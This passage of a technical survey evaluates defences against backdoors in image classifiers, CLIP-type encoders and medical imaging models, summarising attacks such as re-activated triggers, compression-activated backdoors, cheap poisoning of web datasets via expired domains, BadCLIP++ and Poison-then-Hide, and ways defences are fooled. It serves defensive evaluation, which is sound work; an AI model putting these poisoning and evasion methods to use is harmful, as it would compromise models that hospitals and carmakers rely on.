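This attack matters in practice if the owner keeps training the repaired model on data that an attacker can reach, as the hospital might if it later updates its model with scans from the vendor. Min and colleagues also built an attack that leaves the repaired model unchanged and adds a computed perturbation to each triggered image. It raised ASR by 66 points on average and had little effect on clean models. An early version also fooled clean models, so they added a penalty to the computation that removed this effect.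 To compute the perturbations, the attacker needs a retrained copy of the repaired model, which is a stronger requirement than being able to query it.

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, searched for a single small change to the trigger that would make it work again on every image after the model had been repaired. The change could alter each pixel by up to 5% of its range. On CIFAR-10, the repair method FST had reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) of seven attacks from 98.3% to 2.4%. The altered triggers raised it to 96.5% when the attacker could read the repaired model's weights, and to 55.3% when the attacker could only send images and see the model's scores.

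Those numbers are less alarming beside the same search on clean models:

| Dataset and network | Clean model, weights known | Repaired models, weights known | Clean model, queries only | Repaired models, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 51.0% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 53.3% | 67.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
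| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 39.8% | 71.0% | 14.0% | 40.8% |

On CIFAR-10, attacking repaired ResNet-18 models gave an ASR only 9 points higher than attacking a clean model in the same way. The gap was 31 points on Tiny-ImageNet, which is much stronger evidence that a backdoor survived the repair. Zhu and colleagues also raised the ASR of a repaired CLIP model on ImageNet-1K from 26.8% to 80.5%, but their comparison with clean models doesn't include CLIP.

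A second kind of evidence comes from the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored model. The test measures how similar their responses after repair are to their responses before it, so it doesn't depend on fooling the model. A clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model before repair scores 1. FST scored high despite its low ASR, perhaps because it mainly resets the last layer and leaves the earlier layers able to recognise the trigger.

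Testers who planted the backdoor themselves already have what they need for these checks. The easiest check to add to a repair test is to briefly retrain both the repaired model and a clean one with the same fixed number of triggered images. The search for an altered trigger should also use the same pixel limit for both models, and testers should report the difference between the two models' results.

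### Defences offered in reply

Min and colleagues looked for the cause by mixing the weights of a backdoored model with those of its repaired version. With ordinary repairs, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than about half of the mixture. With the ideal repair, ASR stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored model made up more than 80%. Ordinary repairs had apparently left the weights too close to those of the backdoored model.

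Their own repair method, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), is designed to move the model's weights further from the backdoored ones. It uses trigger inversion to make approximate triggered images and gives them correct labels. At each training step, it moves part of the way from the current weights back towards the backdoored ones, calculates the correction that would reduce the error there, and applies it to the current weights. The backdoor is stronger at the point further back, so the correction is larger than one calculated at the current weights.

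After the retraining attack, PAM's average ASR was 4.6% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, about 1% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, far lower than with the earlier repairs. On Tiny-ImageNet, PAM reduced accuracy from 73.1% to 68.2%, a larger drop than the roughly 2 points the paper gives as typical.

The size of the step back also differed between attacks on CIFAR-10, at 0.5 for two and 0.9 for the other two. A defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't choose the size that way. Min and colleagues found that results changed little above 0.3, and suggested choosing the step size by clean accuracy alone. A fair test would fix that rule in advance and include triggers that the inversion method recovers badly.

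Zhu and colleagues tried a simpler defence against attackers who search by sending queries. They added random noise to every incoming image. The strongest noise cut accuracy to 67–70%, but the altered triggers still worked 57–75% of the time.

### Backdoors that appear after compression

Companies often compress a model before installing it in a car or a scanner, by storing its weights with fewer digits (quantisation) or removing some of them (pruning). An attacker can plant a backdoor that stays inactive until the model is compressed. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, reproduced such a backdoor on CIFAR-10. Its attack success rate was 0.4% in the original model and 99.99% after they pruned half the weights.

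One study repaired the original models, then compressed them and measured ASR. Across three attacks that take effect after compression, the average ASR was still 58.5% with fine-pruning and 29.5% with RNP, a more recent pruning method. Testing only the uncompressed models would have missed these backdoors, so a repair test should measure ASR and accuracy on the version that will be in use.

### How much depends on the clean images

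The experiments by Wei and colleagues, described earlier, show how misleading ASR can be when the defender's images differ from the training data. In this example they fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor:

| Clean images used for the repair | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside from the original dataset | 88.7% | 1.9% |
| Same source, altered brightness | 88.2% | 1.6% |
| Synthetic | 86.2% | 3.2% |
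| Taken from ImageNet and shrunk | 76.4% | 1.7% |

The ImageNet pictures worked as well as the original data when judged by ASR, but they reduced accuracy by about 12 points. The loss can be much larger on a harder dataset such as Tiny-ImageNet, where a stronger fine-tuning method with synthetic images left the model with 15.4% accuracy.

Wei and colleagues propose Guided Input Calibration, which adjusts the defender's images before the repair. It changes each image slightly until the suspect model becomes more confident of the correct label, which makes the image more like the model's training data. This raised accuracy from 76.4% to 85.1% with the ImageNet pictures, and from 15.4% to 39.6% on Tiny-ImageNet. ASR rose a little in some cases, since repairing with images that resemble the training data also changes the backdoored model less. The hospital could try this on its own scans, but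 calibration may recover only part of the lost accuracy, as on Tiny-ImageNet.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of images. Logit-Margin Repulsion (LMR), the repair method of Yang and colleagues, works in three steps:

1. It trains a copy of the model to get clean images wrong. The class that the damaged copy still favours is the suspected target class.
2. It trains the model to give this class a much lower score than the strongest other class on clean images from outside it.
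3. It cuts the connections in the last layer that changed most in step 2, then fine-tunes briefly to restore accuracy on the suspected class.

On CIFAR-10, LMR cut the ASR of two attacks to about 0.5% using only ten clean images (0.02% of the training set), or one per class if evenly spread. Using more images mainly improved accuracy. The claim that LMR works with less than 0.1% clean data rests on these CIFAR-10 experiments.

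With 1% clean data, LMR reduced average ASR on a dataset described as ImageNet from 94.2% to 0.7%, while accuracy fell only from 82.5% to 82.3%. The dataset was probably a small subset of ImageNet, because all the accuracies are multiples of 1/1,200 and the ASRs are multiples of 1/1,100, which would fit 12 classes with 100 test images each. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well LMR would repair a model with 1,000 classes.

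The clean images also came from the dataset's own test set, so they matched the training data better than a hospital's scans would. LMR looks for a single target class, so a natural next test would be an attack with several. For any repair method, the tester should vary the number and source of clean images separately, because a method that works with ten images that match the training data may still fail with 2,000 from a different scanner.

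### Input filters

An input filter acts on every image while the model is in use, so its mistakes and delays affect ordinary users. For filters that reject suspicious images, the tester should report the share of clean images rejected and what happens to them, because a hospital can send a rejected scan to a doctor, but a moving car still needs a prediction. For filters that alter images and pass them on, the tester should report how often the model then gives the correct label. Filters for pretrained encoders need further measures, because an encoder doesn't output a class label to check.

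Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, compared four filters on ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

- ShrinkPad shrinks the image and pads it back to its original size.
- ZIP blurs the image and rebuilds it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.
- FLARE looks for suspicious inputs.
- TRIM, the authors' own method, divides the image into regions and replaces the smaller ones, one at a time, with generated content. If the classifier's answer changes, TRIM treats the region as a possible trigger. It then fills in all such regions and classifies the result.

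The table leaves out Dynamic, one of the five attacks in the published ImageNet-10 averages, because its ASR was only 10.5% without any defence, about chance level for ten classes. The last column comes from a separate experiment with another attack, VSSC.

| Filter | Clean accuracy, four attacks | ASR, four attacks | Clean images wrongly flagged, VSSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 95.5% | – |
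| ShrinkPad | 63.0% | 45.5% | 11.0% |
| ZIP | 61.5% | 50.7% | 9.4% |
| FLARE | 54.7% | 13.9% | 8.2% |
| TRIM | 76.4% | 4.8% | 6.2% |

TRIM did best on every measure, though its designers ran the comparison. It still lowered accuracy on clean images by more than 4 points and wrongly flagged about one in sixteen of them. If triggered images are rare, nearly all the images it flags will be clean. FLARE failed in one case that the averages don't show. Against an attack that simulates a physical patch, its attack success rate was 6.4%, but its accuracy on clean images was only 16.3%.

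#### Accuracy on purified images

A filter that removes the trigger can also damage the rest of the image. In *Lite-BD*, Miah and Bi (2026) tested ShrinkPad on CIFAR-10 against SIG, an attack that adds a faint wave pattern. ASR fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, but the model classified only 36.1% of the filtered images correctly. Their own filter, Lite-BD, shrinks each image and enlarges it again with a network trained to restore detail. Averaged over ten attacks, one version gave an ASR of 7.2% and an accuracy of 82.1% on triggered images.

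Results for ZIP differ sharply between the two comparisons. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, its ASR was 5.6% in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests, which used a 3 × 3 pixel patch, and 100% in Miah and Bi's, which used a 6 × 6 patch. Trigger size probably explains much of the difference. Miah and Bi suggest that the diffusion model rebuilds the larger patch along with the picture. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested a 7 × 7 patch, ZIP's ASR rose to 39.1%. A filter test should therefore include several trigger sizes.

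#### Delay

On CIFAR-10, Miah and Bi measured an average of 0.05 seconds per image for Lite-BD, 1.7 for ZIP and 6.2 for SampDetox, another diffusion-based filter. Larger images take longer. TRIM needed about 7 seconds per ImageNet-10 image just to fill in regions, and a car at 50 km/h would travel about 100 metres in that time.

Even that figure may be too low for an unfamiliar image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report 5.9 seconds per reconstruction and about 52 regions per image, or about five minutes per image if TRIM handled the regions one by one. TRIM saves time by storing regions it has already checked, and after 1,000 images it had to reconstruct only 28% of regions. Because the delay depends on what the filter has already processed, testers should report it for both the first images and later ones, and include the slowest cases.

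Faster components can replace the slow ones. The lighter method of filling in a region takes 0.02 seconds, but the ImageNet-10 results come from the slow version. Evaluations should measure accuracy, ASR and delay on the same configuration.

### Certified defences

All the results above concern attacks that somebody tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit. Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in a 2020 paper of that name, is a simple example for poisoned training data:

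1. Divide the training images into groups using a fixed rule that looks at one image at a time. Adding or removing an image then affects only one group.
2. Train a separate model on each group, using fixed random numbers so that the same group always produces the same model.
3. Let every model vote on a new image, and choose the class with the most votes.

Suppose 1,000 models are each trained on a separate group of images. For one test image, 620 models vote "stop", 241 vote "speed limit" and the rest choose other signs. A poisoned training image can corrupt only the model trained on its group. At worst, that model switches from "stop" to "speed limit", which narrows the lead of 379 votes by two. After 189 switches, "stop" still wins by 431 to 430, so the certificate guarantees this prediction against 189 added images, whatever they contain. Altering an existing image counts as removing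 one and adding another, which can affect two models, so the limit for altered images is 94.

The certificate guarantees that the poison hasn't changed the prediction for this exact image, but the prediction may still be wrong. A sticker on the same stop sign may change the votes, so the tester has to calculate a new certificate for the image with the sticker. If the lead is large enough there too, no backdoor within the limit can be responsible for the answer. Testers usually summarise the results as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote gets right with a guarantee against a given number of poisoned images. For backdoors, they should report it on triggered images as well as clean ones.

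The guarantees achieved so far cover fewer changes than some attacks make. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test predictions against nine added images, which corresponds to four altered ones, whereas Narcissus alters 25. If the attacker can change only labels, as in the carmaker's case, every model can safely learn from all the images without their labels, and only the labels need to be divided among the models. This version guaranteed the predictions for half of the test images against more than 300 changed labels, but FLIP changed 1,500.

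This method is difficult to use on larger datasets because each model is trained on only a fraction of the data. Its largest tests appear to be those in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wenxiao Wang and Feizi, 2023), which used ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. ImageNet-1K has about 1,280 images per class, so 100 models would each be trained on about 13 images per class, and 1,000 models on about one. Even if all 1,000 models agreed, the certificate would cover about 250 altered images, or 0.02% of the dataset, while the 1,000-class attack by Lin and colleagues needed about 2,000.

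## Testing defences for encoders pretrained on web data

An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that summarises its content. Most companies download a pretrained encoder instead of training their own, then use it to build products such as medical classifiers or vision-language driving models. A backdoor in one encoder can therefore reach many products.

The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on about 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Training moved the embedding of each image towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. As Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) explain in *CLIP-Inspector*, this allows CLIP to classify images without further training. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP compares the image with every prompt.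 If *sᵢ* is the similarity between the image and prompt *i*, the probability of class *i* is

exp(*sᵢ*/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*/τ),

where τ is a learned constant that sets how much small differences in similarity matter. To change the classes, the user only has to change the prompts.

### What the buyer cannot check

Users of a pretrained encoder usually get the weights but not the training data. OpenAI never published CLIP's training data, and according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), developers of image generators have become cautious about disclosing theirs. Public datasets are too large to inspect by hand. LAION-5B has almost six billion entries, each with a caption and a link to an image. Retraining the encoder would take far more computing power than most users have, and would need another web dataset, which could also be poisoned.

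Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could poison these datasets cheaply by buying expired domains that their links still point to. The attacker can then serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset later. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The attacker can't change the captions, but can choose domains whose pictures already have suitable ones.

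Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP-type model on it. The attack made the model give a chosen picture the attacker's label 60% of the time. The attack used no trigger, so it shows that an attacker can influence a model through a web dataset, but not that a backdoor would work. They also looked for signs that anyone had already poisoned two web datasets this way, and found none.

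Six datasets have since added cryptographic hashes, which are digital fingerprints of the original images. Users can now discard any image that has changed, but harmless resizing also changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, an older web dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched their originals, so a strict check would leave only a third of the dataset. Hashes also can't detect images that were already poisoned when the dataset's makers recorded the hashes, and three datasets published in 2023 had no hashes.

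In 2024, LAION replaced LAION-5B with a version cleaned to remove known illegal content rather than poisoned data. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that the cleaning removed 2,236 links by matching them against lists of such content.

Web data can also create natural trojans. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) traces one to a picture of a birthday cake in CC3M. The researchers recovered a trigger pattern for it from their own CLIP model and from a public one trained on a related dataset. A tester who uses a public encoder as the clean baseline should therefore run the detectors on that encoder first.

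### Measuring attack success without fixed classes

ASR requires a target class, but an encoder has no classes of its own. A tester can supply them in three ways:

- **Text prompts:** the tester writes a list of classes and counts how often triggered images match the target's prompt best.
- **A trained classifier:** the tester leaves the encoder unchanged and trains a simple classifier on its embeddings.
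- **Retrieval:** the tester searches a collection of images and captions with triggered queries and counts how often the top result belongs to the target.

These can give opposite answers, as results from Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, show. The target in these tests was "banana".

| Attack | Text prompts, ImageNet-1K | Trained classifier, ImageNet-1K | Retrieval, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
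| BadNets | 97.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Blended | 99.6% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 76.0% | 58.9% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 87.4% | 96.6% |

The BadNets backdoor almost always worked through prompts and almost never through a classifier on the same encoder. Poisoning had probably moved triggered images close to the word "banana" without making them resemble the pictures of bananas that the new classifier learns from. This backdoor would therefore put a buyer who uses prompts at risk, but might not affect one who trains a classifier. The retrieval figures come from encoders that the researchers had first fine-tuned with the CleanCLIP defence, which may account for part of the drop in that column.

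Attack success rates need a clean baseline here too. If the target class is missing from a dataset, Liang and colleagues count predictions of related classes as successes. On a dataset of pet breeds, where the target was apparently "dog", BadCLIP++ scored 72.9%. But two attacks that had worked less than 3% of the time through prompts scored 56% and 68% on the same test. Dogs make up 25 of the 37 breeds, so a clean classifier would probably score about 68%.

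Searching for a backdoor is also harder before anyone knows the final task. Neural Cleanse and similar methods search class by class, but an encoder's target could be anything a caption can describe. DECREE avoids this problem by searching for a small patch that gives very different images nearly the same embedding. In tests by Liang and colleagues, it flagged 80% of encoders backdoored with BadNets but only 10% of those backdoored with BadCLIP++, and it flagged no clean encoders.

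Shared benchmarks are of little help so far. *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers images, text and audio, but each of its 11 datasets covers only one of the three.

### BadCLIP++ against four groups of defences

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a public CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on 500,000 captioned images, of which they had poisoned 1,500 (0.3%). The trigger is a square resembling a QR code, placed at random and covering about 0.5% of the picture. Their attack, BadCLIP++, inserts a phrase about bananas into the original caption. Earlier attacks replaced the whole caption with one about bananas, which a filter can detect because the new caption doesn't fit the picture. The attacker also computes the square's pattern so that the embeddings of triggered images lie close together and near those of real banana pictures.

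The backdoored model classified 58.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 59.7% before the attack. The table shows how 19 defences performed.

| Group | Defences tested | Result against BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 4 | ASR of 96.3% to 99.99% |
| Model detectors | 3 | Flagged 10% to 30% of backdoored models, and up to 10% of clean ones |
| Input filters | 5 | Close to chance |
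| Data filters and safe training | 7 | Filters found 0.3% to 68% of the poison; safe training left an ASR of 97% or more in three cases and 0.4% in one |

SafeCLIP produced the 0.4% ASR but reduced accuracy to 15.2%. Even without an attack, accuracy with SafeCLIP was only 20.9%, so it would fail any reasonable minimum for accuracy. The paper's abstract reports an ASR above 99.90% under all 19 defences, which doesn't match the results for SafeCLIP or for CleanerCLIP, the fine-tuning method with an ASR of 96.3%.

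The strongest results also require control over the training loss. The full attack adds two terms to it, one to strengthen the link between triggered images and their captions and one to keep the weights near their original values. Without these terms, ASR after CleanCLIP was 81.1% instead of 99.98%. An attacker who only buys expired domains can't change the loss or edit captions, so testers should report results separately for attackers who poison data and attackers who publish a finished encoder.

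Poisoned data alone can still be a serious threat. When Liang and colleagues reused their poisoned pairs on four other models without the extra terms, ASR through a trained classifier was 77% to 99%. The full attack succeeded 65% of the time with physical triggers in real scenes.

### Backdoors that fine-tuning activates

Many buyers fine-tune the whole encoder on their own images. This often weakens a backdoor, but Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, designed one that stays inactive until the buyer does it. The attacker publishes the encoder and has no access to the buyer's data or training, but must guess the type of task and the target class, and collect some similar images. The attack has three steps:

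1. Fine-tune several copies of the encoder to imitate what buyers might do. Then compute a faint trigger that works on these copies but not on the original.
2. Train the encoder on the expected task and the backdoor together.
3. Train it further so that triggered images no longer produce the target class, while keeping the weights close to the original ones.

In the main test, the buyer fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to sort aerial photographs into 45 classes, with "parking lot" as the target. ASR rose from 0.01% before fine-tuning to 87.1% afterwards, and from 6.1% to 60.4% for a CLIP encoder. Learning the real task in step 2 appears to be important, since versions of the encoder that were more accurate on the aerial photographs before release tended to have a higher ASR after fine-tuning.

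The low ASR before fine-tuning isn't reassuring, because the ResNet-50 classified only 2.1% of aerial photographs correctly at that stage, about the same as guessing. A tester has to adapt the encoder to a task before ASR means much.

Defences also need testing both immediately after they are applied and after the buyer fine-tunes the defended encoder on clean images. The table shows ASR at both points for each defence.

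| Defence | Applied to | ASR after the defence | ASR after further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Published encoder | 0.01% | 87.1% |
| Fine-pruning | Published encoder | 0.2% | 60.5% |
| Fine-pruning | Fine-tuned model | 20.1% | 47.6% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | Published encoder | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | Fine-tuned model | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | Published encoder | 3.8% | 47.5% |
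| MIMIC, pruned reference | Fine-tuned model | 2.9% | 25.1% |

MIMIC trains the suspect encoder to imitate a reference encoder. It worked best with a reference known to be clean, but a buyer who had a clean encoder could use that instead. A more realistic version uses a pruned copy of the suspect encoder as the reference, but about half of the attack could then return. Another repair method, MARTINI, left an attack success rate of 81.5% after further fine-tuning. Of two detection methods, Neural Cleanse flagged one of five fine-tuned models but identified the wrong classes, and DECREE flagged none.

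The choice of fine-tuning data can hide the backdoor from a tester. In a smaller experiment, the attacker prepared an encoder for photographs of house numbers. Fine-tuning on similar photographs gave an ASR of 54.1%, but the trigger had almost no effect after fine-tuning on handwritten digits, which have the same ten classes. The backdoor also disappeared if the buyer's data included every image the attacker had poisoned, correctly labelled. To test a suspect encoder, the buyer should therefore use its own data and training procedure, and put a clean encoder through the same steps.

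Jin and colleagues' main ASR includes target-class images. They also report a stricter rate, which counts only images from other classes whose prediction changes to the target when they add the trigger. In a two-class test on tissue slides with a DINOv2-family encoder, the main ASR was 71.5% and the stricter rate was 40.5%.

### Counting the clean inputs a filter rejects

The input filter DeDe works much like DEFUSE, rejecting images that it rebuilds badly from their embeddings. It cut the ASR of Poison-then-Hide from 87.1% to 17.7% on the ResNet-50, but accepted only 21.2% of clean images.

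Jin and colleagues also report that the attack succeeded on 95.6% of the triggered images that DeDe accepted. If 17.7% of all triggered images were both accepted and successfully attacked, DeDe must have accepted about 17.7 / 95.6 = 18.5% of all triggered images. It therefore accepted clean and triggered images at almost the same rate, and a filter that rejected four images in five at random would have done about as well. On CLIP, DeDe accepted 11.1% of clean images and, by the same calculation, 10.6% of triggered ones.

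Filters for training data can have the same problem. In the BadCLIP++ experiments, the PSBD filter discarded about half of the clean pairs whatever the attack. It caught 94.2% of the BadNets poison but only 0.3% of the BadCLIP++ poison. At those rates, filtering all 500,000 pairs would remove about 251,000 clean pairs and four or five poisoned ones, doubling the poisoning rate from 0.3% to 0.6%. Another filter, VDC, caught 58.2% of the BadCLIP++ poison and discarded 29.4% of the clean pairs.

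A tester can prevent such misleading results by fixing the share of clean inputs that a filter may reject, for example 5%, before measuring how much of the attack it stops.

### CLIP-Inspector, a defence that worked

Jindal and colleagues designed CLIP-Inspector for customers who pay a company to adapt CLIP to their task. The company leaves both encoders unchanged and trains a small extra network that adjusts the prompts to each image. A dishonest company can put the backdoor in that network, where methods that examine only the encoders can't find it.

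CLIP-Inspector is a form of trigger inversion. For each class, it searches for one faint change that makes 1,000 unrelated, unlabelled images match that class better than any other. It flags the model if this is much easier for one class than for the rest. Unlike Neural Cleanse, it lets the change cover the whole image.

Jindal and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector on 50 models from ten datasets. It flagged 38 of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of the ten clean ones. Its ROC-AUC was 0.97, compared with 0.50 for Neural Cleanse. All three errors occurred on datasets whose classes are hard to tell apart, such as types of aircraft. The researchers also tried an adaptive attack that trains the model to ignore slightly altered triggers. They report that CLIP-Inspector still detected it reliably, and that the attack's ASR fell by 30 to 40 points.

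CLIP-Inspector was also the only one of seven defences that worked against Poison-then-Hide. Jin and colleagues adapted it to fully fine-tuned CLIP models, and it flagged all five. They then fine-tuned the models on correctly labelled images that carried the recovered trigger. ASR fell to 2.15%, and accuracy was 95.1%. An accurate clean model would have about the same ASR by their main measure, because the target class is one of 45 and makes up 2.2% of the images. They did not run the detector on any clean CLIP models, so the false positive rate in this setting is unknown. Fine-tuning the repaired models again would show whether the backdoor can return, as it did with other defences.

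The method also needs a list of possible target classes. Jindal and colleagues scanned at most 50 classes per model and always included the true target. This setup suits a customer who knows the final task, but not someone checking an encoder before its use is decided. Scanning 50 classes took just under an hour on one high-end graphics processor, so scanning 1,000 could take up to 20 hours. It would also need a newly calibrated threshold.

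### The size of the encoders tested

Almost all of these results come from small encoders. The main BadCLIP++ tests used a ResNet-50, as did most of the defence tests against Poison-then-Hide. The experiment with house numbers and handwritten digits used an even smaller ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights. CLIP-Inspector's results come from ViT-B/16, whose image encoder has about 86 million weights. The largest version of DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025, has about 7 billion. These experiments don't show whether backdoors in an encoder that large would be easier or harder to remove.

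The amount of training data differs as well. Liang and colleagues poisoned 1,500 of the 500,000 pairs they used to fine-tune CLIP after its original training. Those 1,500 pairs would make up only 0.0004% of CLIP's original 400 million, and the experiments don't show whether the backdoor would still form at that rate. Carlini and colleagues trained on a dataset of that size, but their attack didn't use a trigger. Claims about defences for web-trained encoders should therefore specify the largest encoder tested and whether it was poisoned during its original training or afterwards.

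## Testing in medical imaging

Researchers have planted backdoors in many kinds of medical model but have rarely compared standard defences on them. The large comparison by Abad and colleagues used no medical images. Most medical studies introduce a new attack and run a few defences against it to show that it still works, so the researchers have little reason to tune those defences well.

### Early attacks and the defences tried on them

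*Backdoor Attacks to Deep Neural Network-Based System for COVID-19 Detection* (2021) attacked COVID-Net, an open-source model that sorts chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. The researchers put a bright 5 × 5 pixel square on 698 of 6,978 training images, changed their labels and fine-tuned the model. The attacks succeeded 85% to 100% of the time. They then fine-tuned the backdoored models on 6,980 other, clean images, as a hospital might. Accuracy returned almost to its original level, but attacks with a fixed target class still succeeded 60% to 80% of the time.

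Those rates include all 150 test images, 50 of which already belonged to the target class. If the model classified those 50 correctly, it assigned 40% to 70% of the other 100 to the target class. That share is still high, even though fine-tuning used more than three times as many clean scans as the hospital described earlier has.

*FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) presents a trigger for several kinds of medical image. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The attacker mixes some low-frequency amplitudes from an unrelated photograph into the scan and leaves the phases unchanged. This shifts brightness and contrast slightly but keeps shapes in place.

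On ISIC-2019, a set of 25,331 skin images with eight diagnoses, FIBA and three older attacks all succeeded more than 99% of the time. Feng and colleagues then tried several defences, including Neural Cleanse, which gives each model an anomaly index and flags any model whose index is above 2.

| Model | Neural Cleanse index | STRIP |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.83 | – |
| BadNets | 2.56 | Detected |
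| Blended | 1.68 | Detected |
| WaNet | 1.89 | Missed |
| FIBA | 1.26 | Missed |

Fine-pruning cut the attack success rate of BadNets to below 10% once it had removed 40% of the neurons in a layer, but FIBA's rate stayed above 90% even with 80% removed. DF-TND, a backdoor detector, gave FIBA a lower suspicion score than any other attack. Without a clean model's score for comparison, this result doesn't show whether DF-TND missed FIBA.

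Later tests are also narrow. *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models* (2024) found that PatchGuard, a certified defence against small patches, gave inadequate protection on COVID-19 X-rays. Sudheer tested ten defences on a brain-tumour MRI classifier that ten clients had trained jointly, and none met the study's combined criteria for success. Some of these defences screen the clients' updates during training, so a hospital that buys a finished model could not use them.

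### Few classes and rare diseases

Many medical models have only two classes, and Neural Cleanse can't detect backdoors in them. It measures how far each class's mask size is from the median, then divides that distance by 1.48 times the median distance to get an anomaly index. With two classes, the median is halfway between the two mask sizes, so both distances are equal and both indices are 1/1.48, or about 0.67, whatever the mask sizes are. The detector therefore passes every two-class model, even if a single pixel controls the output.

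With three classes, the index for the smallest mask depends mostly on how close the other two masks are in size. Masks of 60, 100 and 110 pixels give the smallest an index of 2.7, so the detector flags the model. Masks of 20, 100 and 180 pixels give an index of only 0.67, although the smallest mask is much smaller. A tester can avoid this problem by comparing each class's mask with the mask for the same class in clean models trained for the same task.

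STRIP, which blends an incoming image with clean ones and flags it if the prediction stays the same, has a different problem. If most scans are healthy, it will often blend two healthy scans. The result probably still looks healthy, so the prediction stays "normal" even without a trigger. A scan with a trigger for "normal", which is the hospital's main fear, would behave the same way.

When a task has only two classes, every misclassified diseased scan is labelled "normal", so a clean model that misses 10% of diseased scans has a baseline attack success rate (ASR) of 10% for attacks that target "normal".

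Activation clustering has the same problem with rare diseases as with the small classes of ImageNet-1K, where the smaller cluster would contain the clean images. The training set used in the attack on COVID-Net had only 258 COVID-19 scans. When COVID-19 was the target class, it grew to 931 images, 698 (75%) of which had the trigger. Even if activation clustering separated these images perfectly, it would delete the 233 untouched COVID-19 scans and keep the poisoned images.

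Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, measured how class size affects this method. If the target class makes up a share *q* of the original data and the attacker relabels a share *p* of the dataset into it, the poisoned share of the class is

*p* / (*q* + *p*).

Tamang's version flags the smaller cluster only if it contains at most 35% of the class. On a two-class set of chest X-rays, the target class made up 25.8% of the data, so at a poisoning rate of 10%, poisoned images made up 28% of the class. Clustering caught 99.5% of the poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, the same rate left half of the class poisoned, and clustering flagged nothing in any of five runs, although the attack success rate was 97.2%.

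The method did better on the X-rays, probably because their target class was larger, so the result may not extend to rarer diseases. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the poisoned share of a target class passes 35% if that class makes up less than about 19% of the data. The X-rays were also only 28 × 28 pixels.

### Uncertain labels, small lesions and fine grey levels

Doctors often disagree about scans, so medical datasets contain many doubtful labels even without an attack. Suppose a set of 10,000 scans has 500 honest but doubtful labels and 100 that an attacker changed. An audit that deleted all 600 would remove five honest cases for every poisoned one. The model might then get worse at subtle cases while its accuracy on obvious ones stayed the same. Testers can detect this loss by having several doctors label the test scans and reporting results separately for scans on which the doctors disagree.

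Lesions can be as small as triggers. The COVID-Net images were 480 pixels wide, so if one covers 40 cm of the body, the 5 × 5 pixel trigger is about 4 mm across, the size of a small lung nodule. A filter that blurs the image or replaces small suspicious regions may remove the nodule along with the trigger. This would barely change average accuracy if few patients have small nodules, so the tester should report sensitivity (the share of diseased patients that the model detects) by lesion size.

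Medical scanners often record more shades of grey than an ordinary screen image can hold. A 12-bit scan has 4,096 grey levels and an 8-bit screen image has 256, so converting the scan merges about 16 neighbouring levels into one. An attacker can hide a trigger in the small differences that this conversion removes. If a filter checks the 8-bit copy that doctors view but the model reads the 12-bit file, the filter never receives the trigger.

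A hospital's image-processing software can also erase a trigger. In *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026) changed every black background pixel in brain MRI images from 0 to 1. The attack succeeded on all 150 triggered test images with each of three networks. But if the software rescales each image so that its darkest pixel becomes 0, the trigger disappears. An attacker can prevent this by leaving one pixel at 0. Testers should therefore insert triggers into the original files and run them through all the processing that the hospital uses.

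Medical imaging datasets often contain several images from the same patient. Nikulins and colleagues cut three-dimensional MRI scans into slices and used 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing, but they don't mention keeping each patient's slices in the same subset. Neighbouring slices look almost alike, so a random split would put near-copies of the training images in the test set. A defence that damaged the model might then still appear to preserve accuracy, because the network had memorised images of those patients.

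### Segmentation

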